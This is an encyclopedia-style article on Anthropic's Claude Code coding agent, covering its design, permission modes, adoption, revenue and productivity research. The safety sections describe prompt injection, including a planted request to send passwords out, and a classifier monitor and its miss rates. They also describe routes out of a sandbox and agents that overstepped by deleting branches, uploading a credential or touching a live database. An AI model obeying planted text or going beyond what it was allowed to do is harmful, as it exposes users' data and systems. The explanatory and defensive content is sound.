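# Claude Code: Anthropic's coding agent, its adoption and its misuse

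## What Claude Code is and how it works

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a programming task over many steps instead of only suggesting text. Claude Code usually runs on the user's own computer in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. It can search and read files, change code and run any command that the user could run. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. Programmers quickly adopted it, as did some criminals, including an extortionist whose operation Anthropic reported in August 2025.

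Programmers already had two other ways of getting code from a language model. Completion tools, such as early versions of GitHub Copilot, predict the next few words or lines as the programmer types. A chatbot answers a question with a block of code, which the programmer copies into a file and runs. If the code fails, the programmer pastes the error message into the chat and asks again. An agent does these steps itself, editing the file, running the code and responding to errors. Anthropic likewise distinguishes a chat assistant, which produces text that the user must apply, from an agent, which makes the changes while the user watches, redirects it or walks away.

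Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic. The company released it as a limited research preview on February 24, 2025, the same day as the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced its general release on May 22, 2025, along with the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. By then Claude Code also worked inside the widely used VS Code and JetBrains code editors, and a trial version worked on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's shared code.

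### The agent loop

The model in Claude Code takes in text and produces text. To open a file or run a command, it has to write a request in a fixed format, which the program around it carries out, sending back the result as text. The model then writes its next request. Anthropic calls the surrounding program a harness and the repeated cycle the agent loop.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. Claude Code sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model requests a run of the project's tests, and Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests auth.ts and its test file, and Claude Code returns their contents. If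 the user had not named a file, the model would have had to look for it, and Claude Code has separate tools for searching file names and file contents. With the code and the error messages now in its input, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run.

In Anthropic's example, all three tests now pass and the session ends. Real bugs often take more than one edit. If a test still fails, Claude Code sends the new error message back to the model like any other result, the model requests another edit, and Claude Code runs the tests again. Once they pass, the model can request a commit, a recorded change to the code, if the user has asked for one. Claude Code's built-in instructions have it add a line to the commit crediting Claude as co-author, which the user can switch off. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, normally with a sentence or two on what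 it changed.

The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so a quick question may take a single cycle and a large reorganisation of the code several dozen. This process depends on informative results, because a badly written test that passes for the wrong reason will end the session just as a correct repair would.

### Memory, subagents and outside tools

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a Claude Code session, everything counts against that limit, including the conversation, every file the model has read and the output of every command. As the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the older part of the session with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and the important pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that it may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

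Lasting instructions therefore belong in a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session and which survives compaction. A team might use it to record how to build the project, where certain files live, and which conventions to follow. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines, because longer ones use up the window and the model follows them less reliably. It also recommends instructions concrete enough to check, so "Use 2-space indentation" is better than "Format code properly". The file only guides the model, however. A user who wants to rule an action out has to write a permission rule or a hook, a small script that Claude Code runs at a set point in the loop and that can block the action whatever the model requests. (The extortionist of 2025 used a CLAUDE.md file too, for standing instructions on attacks.)

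Claude Code also keeps its own notes between sessions, including a user's corrections and preferences. It loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes when a session begins.

Subagents also save space. The main agent can hand a subtask, such as searching hundreds of files, to a second instance of the model with its own context window. The subagent normally starts without the main conversation, works through its own loop, and returns only a final report, so the material it read doesn't take up space in the main session. However, the main agent doesn't see the evidence behind the report unless it looks it up.

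Claude Code relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for anything beyond the computer's own files and commands. MCP is a common standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server might give the agent access to a company's database, a web browser or a task tracker. Descriptions of these extra tools could fill much of the context window before work begins, so by default Claude Code loads each description only when the model needs it.

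### Permission prompts, sandboxes and the cost of asking

An agent that can run any command can do serious damage. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples. One agent deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. In each case the model was working on the user's task, with no attacker involved, and went further than the user had intended.

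Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, such as an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation". Whatever the agent reads goes into the same context window as the user's request, and the model may mistake the planted instructions for the user's. Prompt injection matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent can act on what it reads.

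The original safeguard against both was the permission prompt, which asked the user to approve an action. At launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users tired of the prompts within weeks. They approved roughly 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users had stopped checking. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests and approve the routine ones with little scrutiny.

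Many users no longer answer the permission prompts. The --dangerously-skip-permissions option turns them off, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. These rules often approve any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

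In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong. This requires someone to be watching, and some runs are now too long for that. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that the Japanese company Rakuten had left Claude Opus 4 working alone on a piece of code for seven hours. By 2026 the robotics company Nuro was running research agents in Claude Code overnight and reviewing their output in the morning.

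In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold regardless of the model's input or reasoning. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox must restrict both files and the network, because a hijacked agent could otherwise send out the user's secret keys over an open network, or use open file access to alter the system, escape the sandbox and reach the network. Commands can run within these limits without a permission prompt, and Anthropic measured an 84% drop in such prompts.

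According to the same announcement, the sandbox would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection. That claim is too strong for the sandbox on a user's own machine. It covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's current documentation, while Claude Code's file and web tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also request to rerun it outside, subject to the user's permission settings. Users also have to allow access for each tool that needs more files or another network address.

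Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt at a middle course. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a research preview, available first to Team customers. A second model, the classifier, examines commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. In the original design, Anthropic withheld tool output so that hostile text could not reach the classifier. It also withheld the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action.

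In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

A later experiment suggests that few people check permission prompts that carefully. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Neither would have stopped 110 of them. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in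 the test environment, so people guarding their own files would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

There is limited evidence on how well the classifier stops prompt injection. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test gives little information about what the classifier adds. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier harder, using synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

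### The Agent SDK and the move to the cloud

The agent loop is not specific to programming, and Anthropic also offers it separately. The general release of Claude Code in May 2025 included the Claude Code SDK, a software development kit that lets other developers build on the same core. Anthropic renamed it the Claude Agent SDK in September 2025.

A developer who uses the kit from Python or TypeScript gets Claude Code's loop, built-in tools, subagents, compaction and connections to MCP servers. The developer's program sends a request and receives a stream of messages as the agent works. The program can also supply extra tools, approve or refuse each action, cap the number of cycles and set a spending limit in dollars. Neither cycles nor spending is capped by default. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in regular use, since a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can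 keep the agent running for a long time.

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic launched as a research preview on October 20, 2025, runs the agent in the cloud instead of on the user's computer. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025), the user sets a task in the browser, and the service copies the project into a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from others) that Anthropic manages. The agent edits and tests the code there, then sends the changes to a separate branch of the project. The user can review them and open a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shared code. Several tasks can run at once.

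The virtual machine exists for one task and holds only that project, so mistakes inside it do little damage. InfoQ reported that Willison, who tried the service before its launch, described it as Claude Code running in an Anthropic container with the permission prompts skipped. A separate program, called a proxy, keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the machine and checks each exchange with GitHub, for example to make sure that the agent sends changes only to the agreed branch. Network access depends on the user's settings, and hostile text can do more harm in a session with wide access.

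### Claude Code in late 2026

The web version left preview in September 2026 under the name cloud sessions, and Anthropic is testing a variant that runs on a customer's own machines. Users can also reach Claude Code through a desktop app, the workplace chat service Slack and the automated systems that companies use to test and release software. Claude Code runs the same loop in all of them. An experimental feature called agent teams lets several sessions share a task list and message each other.

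How much the agent may do without asking depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic now offers six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only actions | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | Also edits and simple file commands within the project | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Plan | Exploring the project and writing a plan | Editing normally waits until the user approves the plan |
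| Auto | Most reading, and most edits within the project | The classifier allows or blocks most of them |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and those the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few especially dangerous actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscriptions in August 2026. In current versions, most new sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in it, whatever the customer's plan. Agents built with the SDK start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it. The sandbox remains off by default and does not work on Windows without a Linux layer. A programmer who installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings will therefore usually have a second model checking the agent's commands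 but no sandbox.

The classifier considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy of the project). But it rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost if compaction deletes the message that stated it. Anthropic tells users to write a rule blocking the action if they need a guarantee, and still advises them to review the agent's actions themselves in sensitive operations.

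## Adoption and revenue

Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release. Anthropic announced the figure that December together with its purchase of Bun, a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Claude Code already relied on Bun, which had helped Anthropic build Claude Code's new installer, and the company wanted Bun's engineers to make the agent faster and more stable. Bun had more than 7 million downloads a month at the time, and Anthropic promised to keep it open source.

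Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so for a fast-growing product it is far above revenue over the past twelve months. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate at over $2.5 billion, in a funding announcement quoted by Willison (2026). That is about $208 million a month, or 18% of Anthropic's total run-rate of $14 billion. Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it can't have been much above $1.2 billion on January 1, and most of the growth since November came in the six weeks after that date.

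A single unusual month can distort a run-rate. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Willison (2026) pointed out that multiplying such a month by twelve adds $6 billion to the run-rate. The writer Ed Zitron doubted the $30 billion run-rate that Anthropic reported for the whole company in the spring. Willison replied that Anthropic had put its figures in announcements to investors, where lying would be securities fraud.

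In late May 2026, Anthropic announced a revenue run-rate of $47 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, later put Anthropic's revenue for April to June at $11.6 billion, a pace of about $46 billion a year, which supports the announced figure. Both figures cover the whole company, so they can't be used to check Claude Code's revenue.

### Where the larger figures come from

Press reports put Claude Code's run-rate above $6 billion in March 2026, $10 billion in April and $14 billion in June. *退訂潮？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, credits these figures to TickerTrends, a firm that estimates companies' sales from outside data. They are not Anthropic's own, but TickerTrends extrapolated them from Anthropic's February figure, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Any error in the method could therefore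 have grown each month.

Anthropic had not yet published figures for Claude Code in July 2025. Sacra's estimate for that month, in Asplund's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, was $400 million, about 8% of the company's revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the whole company's revenue run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

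| Date | Claude Code run-rate | Whose figure | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.4 billion | Asplund | $5 billion |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Anthropic | $9 billion (end of year) |
| February 12, 2026 | over $2.5 billion | Anthropic | $14 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $6.3 billion | TickerTrends | about $30 billion |
| End of April 2026 | $10.3 billion | TickerTrends | – |
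| June 2026 | over $14 billion | TickerTrends | $47 billion (late May) |
| August 10, 2026 | $15.1 billion | TickerTrends | $65 billion (end of July) |

TickerTrends' weekly estimates show Claude Code's growth nearly stopping in July. The estimate was $14.4 billion on July 13 and $14.5 billion on August 3, then jumped to $15.1 billion a week later. Most of the widely quoted 5.2% growth over four weeks came from that last week, and a one-week jump in such an estimate may be noise.

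The August estimate is about 22% of TickerTrends' estimate for Anthropic as a whole. Sacra puts the company's run-rate at about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. If Claude Code's share were unchanged, it would account for roughly $17.5 billion of that, but this is a calculation, not a published figure. In late August, Huxiu still treated the February number as the official reference point for Claude Code alone.

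### Users and commits

Anthropic also said in February that the number of weekly Claude Code users had doubled since January 1, but it did not give a total.

Another estimate from that month, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that Claude Code produced about 4% of all public commits on GitHub. The firm's *Claude Code is the inflection point* also predicted that the tool would drive exceptional revenue growth at Anthropic. Counts like this generally depend on the credit line that Claude Code adds to its commits. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page on a site that tracks 35 coding agents, uses these credits. It had counted 12.5 million public commits and pull requests by June 9, 2026, the most for any agent, but its estimates can swing by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next.

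Users can switch the credit off, which makes these counts too low, but a credited commit may also be largely a person's work. Amplifying warns that its sample measures neither total usage nor market share. A larger gap is that public counts leave out private projects, where companies keep most of their software. Businesses already supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue in February, according to the website Mentat, so the 4% figure gives little information about the customers who pay the most.

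Weave, which tracks AI use at more than 200 companies, has better evidence on those customers. Its figures, published by The Information and relayed by Huxiu, show that active Claude Code users at these companies tripled in the first half of 2026 while the cost per user more than doubled, so total spending must have risen more than sixfold. TickerTrends' estimates imply about an elevenfold rise over roughly the same months. Companies that track their AI use may not be typical, but both sources indicate very steep growth.

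### Subscriptions, metered use and the cost of long sessions

Customers pay for Claude Code by subscription or by usage. Subscriptions have a fixed monthly fee, starting at $20, and limit use over five-hour windows. Customers who pay by usage pay for every token the model reads or writes. A token is a chunk of text about the size of a short word.

A subscription gives heavy users a large discount. Willison calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that 30 days of his Claude Code use would have cost $1,199.79 at metered prices, while he was paying $100 a month. Large companies no longer get this discount and instead pay a $20 fee per user plus metered prices for all usage.

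Those prices depend on the model. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with $2 and $10 for the smaller Sonnet 5.

A session's cost grows faster than its length, because the model rereads the whole conversation in every cycle of the agent loop. If each cycle adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 110,000 tokens over 10 cycles and 10.1 million over 100 cycles, about 92 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, the input would cost $1.10 for the short session and $101 for the long one.

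Anthropic reduces this cost with a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed. Rereading from the cache cost $0.25 per million tokens with Fable 5.1. If every reread came from the cache, input would cost about 22 cents for the short session and about $4.50 for the long one, still about twenty times as much for ten times as many steps. Running agents in parallel increases the cost further because each has its own context window. Anthropic estimates that agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when their members work in plan mode.

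*A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's guidance for companies puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users staying below $30 a day. Until April 2026, the guidance gave $6 a day. An Anthropic spokesperson said that prices had not changed and that the new number reflected actual usage. The increase may have built up over many months before Anthropic revised the guidance.

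In June 2026 an investor told Axios that the reaction against AI bills was a risk worth monitoring, and Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, called the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". In August some subscribers threatened to move to OpenAI's Codex when a temporary 50% increase in their usage allowance was due to end, according to 鉅亨網. Dozens of other subscribers told Business Insider that they had cancelled over the invisible watermarks that Anthropic was adding to text from new models, though the company said it saw no marked rise in cancellations.

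### The share-listing filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. It compares spending with and without Claude Code, and secondary accounts have described the comparison in different ways.

In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, or somewhat less than $1,500 a month.

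The article's summary leaves out the 5% and says Claude Code users in general spend 20 times as much as everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, calls the lower-spending group "non-coding" users, although people can write code with Claude without using Claude Code. Applying the multiple only to the 5% fits Anthropic's cost guidance much better, since the guidance of $150 to $250 a month would be far too low if the average Claude Code user cost nearly $1,500. An ordinary Claude Code user probably costs two or three times as much as a colleague without it, and a small group of very heavy users costs far more.

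The filing doesn't give the number of daily, monthly or paying users, according to Wallstreetcn. The filing divides revenue by how customers pay, not by product. In the first half of 2026, metered use brought in $13.1 billion and subscriptions $3.2 billion. Claude Code contributes to both, so these figures don't show its share of revenue.

### Cursor and Codex

Some of Anthropic's largest customers are also its competitors. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, buys access to Claude and resells it to programmers as part of its product. GitHub Copilot and the agent company Cognition do the same. Anthropic earns money when a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor, but it would rather that programmer used Claude Code, where it also controls the product and the customer relationship. Anthropic's subscriptions make it harder for Cursor to compete, because a company that buys Claude at close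 to metered prices can't easily match a $100 plan that covers $1,200 of use.

Cursor has an interest in using suppliers other than Anthropic. In 2025, Asplund described Cursor as joining forces with OpenAI against Anthropic, after OpenAI released GPT-5 at less than half the average running cost of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was well ahead at the time, with 54% of business spending on AI models for coding, according to a November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic.

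Since then, the stronger challenge has come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users on June 2, 2026, and the head of Codex put the number above 20 million in August.

The two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing. Between the two counts, OpenAI brought Codex into ChatGPT alongside ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and its July figure of 10 million covered both. Internal OpenAI data that CNBC obtained also attributed the 20 million to coding and work agents together. Even in June, about a fifth of Codex users were analysts, marketers and other people outside software development. Huxiu points out that a fair comparison would add the users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office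 work, to those of Claude Code.

The revenue comparison is even weaker. TickerTrends estimated that Codex's revenue grew 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, four times as fast as Claude Code's, to an annual rate of $8.8 billion. But it calculated this by estimating OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assigning a fixed 45% of it to Codex. The 20.8% is therefore the estimated growth of all of OpenAI's business revenue, and would have been the same if Codex had grown much faster or slower than the rest.

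Claude Code seems to have lost some ground in the summer, as growth in Anthropic's total revenue fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown on a run of unpopular Claude models and a strong one from OpenAI, and expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter. The Information interviewed customers in July and found that many of their engineers were unwilling to give up Claude Code even as it became more expensive. One customer, Workato, used it for 80% of its AI coding and Codex for the other 20%.

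## Effects on how programmers work

Engineers who won't give up Claude Code evidently value it, but that doesn't show how much more they get done. The work has clearly changed, though. A programmer using Claude Code describes a task, lets the agent carry it out and checks the result, often with other sessions running. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own engineers and researchers, one participant estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it, and some always had several instances of Claude running.

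The study included 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions that involved building new features grew from 14% to 37%.

Engineers mostly handed Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or dull. They kept high-level design and decisions that required knowledge of the organisation for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

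Some users supervise coding agents far less than others do. In "vibe coding" sessions, the user leaves nearly all the coding to the agent. The share of these sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within months.

### Reported and measured productivity

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and being 50% more productive, up from 20%. Merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67% when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code. But respondents thought that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, so part of the extra output was optional work such as dashboards and small tools.

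These respondents worked for Anthropic, and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong views on Claude may also have been more likely to reply. Even so, some reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to debug its code or understand code they hadn't written.

Developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards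 believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers mainly used the Cursor editor rather than Claude Code, with older models (Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet), and only 44% had used Cursor before. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. An agent probably helps least when the programmer already knows a large project well, and Anthropic's engineers tended to do that kind of work themselves.

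METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, when open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

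METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

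Respondents to a separate METR survey (2026) estimated a median gain of 3x in speed, but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses usage logs to follow tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted throughout the study. Microsoft's engineers already had AI tools in their editors, so this is the gain from adding a command-line agent. But the engineers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools, and the 24% covers both products. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, announced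 internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI.

### What happens to Claude Code's pull requests

A count of merged pull requests is useful only if merging means that the code was good. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 Claude Code pull requests to 157 open-source projects. They dated from the tool's release in February 2025 to the end of April, a period when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model. The study compared them with an equal-sized sample of pull requests without Claude Code's credit line, by the same people in the same projects.

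The projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among accepted requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others consisted of a single commit, which the study counts as needing no changes. By that measure, the projects accepted about 46% of all Claude Code pull requests without changes. But a programmer may correct an agent's code before committing it, so a single commit doesn't prove that the agent's original code needed no changes.

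Among the 214 requests that changed before merging, 47.7% needed bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes and 27.1% restructuring. Claude was credited as a co-author on some of the revisions in 41.1% of these requests.

Watanabe and colleagues attribute most rejections to circumstances in the project rather than flaws in the code. That conclusion is weakly supported, because 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests had no explanation. Eleven were rejected because the team had solved the problem another way, five existed only to trigger automated checks, three were too large to review, and three were out of date. Only four had clear technical faults, but the unexplained cases could include many more. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a later hand-labelled sample of rejected agent pull requests, in which the main causes were reviewers abandoning them, duplicated work, and failing builds or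 tests.

Acceptance of a pull request is weak evidence of its quality. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) checked 2,019 pull requests from Claude Code users and found that 95% had been merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

Hua's main study relied on a US export control directive that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

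Better models may still be useful. In Hua's data on other model upgrades, developers who switched were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so that rate could hardly rise. The number merged per week has no such upper limit, and after an upgrade it rose 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch, with a range from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise. This is better evidence against a large immediate gain, though it compares only the week before each upgrade with the week after.

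### Code quality and security

Most studies of code quality after merging cover several agents at once. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first agent-written pull request, using similar projects as controls. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18%, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by about 39%. Output increased substantially only in projects with no sign of earlier AI use, and the gain came mostly at the start.

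Written instructions may limit how much complexity agents add to code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that complexity rose by 52.7% in the projects with the least developed agent configuration and by 26.7% in the rest. But careful teams may be more likely to write such instructions, so adding a CLAUDE.md file to another project might not have the same benefit.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examines Claude Code separately from four other agents. Claude Code's pull requests had more "code smells" (signs of poor design) and waited longer for a first review. They were also about eight times the median size of the other groups' requests, so the study can't fully separate the effect of size from that of the agent. It found no sign so far of the costly maintenance that critics had predicted. This finding and the result from Agarwal and colleagues could both be right, since code can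 become harder to follow without anyone having to undo it soon.

The closest security comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), tested a Claude model rather than Claude Code in ordinary use. It found vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's solutions to 600 tasks, against 22.7% of human solutions. The gap was clearest in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) and not statistically significant in Java. One recurring flaw was command injection, which lets an attacker's input run as a command on the computer. The tasks came from a set that earlier AI models had failed, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

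Raw counts of security warnings can also be misleading. A single rule flagged a third of the vulnerabilities in the SWE-chat sessions. It covers GitHub automation scripts that use version labels someone could later point at different code.

### Reviewers and skills

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers.

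*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 60.7% considered low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a problem, though only 25.9% called them a major one. Who bears the burden of review depends on the project. Hua's developers mostly merged their own work, so there may have been no other reviewer to burden. Maintainers of a popular project may have to review code that strangers submitted without reading it.

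Reviewing code also takes skills that programmers may lose, or never acquire, if an agent writes the code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Some of its engineers do tasks without Claude to stay in practice, while others said they were learning faster with it. A senior engineer said junior colleagues now came with fewer questions, although they got better answers from Claude.

Outside evidence gives some support to the worry. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found in a user study that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code. The sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short to measure long-term loss of skill.

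*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of elite competitions. The study covers AI use in general and can't show that AI caused the difference, but it suggests that the effect depends on whether people use AI to replace practice or to add to it.

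### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code's preview, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article compares quarterly output with 2021–2025, but the 2024 baseline fits its data better because output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

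Lines of code measure volume, but a programmer who replaces 50 lines with ten that do the same job has usually improved the program. AI can also make code longer. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. When code takes little effort to produce, people also produce more code they hardly need. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

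Anthropic still thinks the gain is large. It says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and that the increase fits employees' own impressions. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company also cites results, such as more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold and that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

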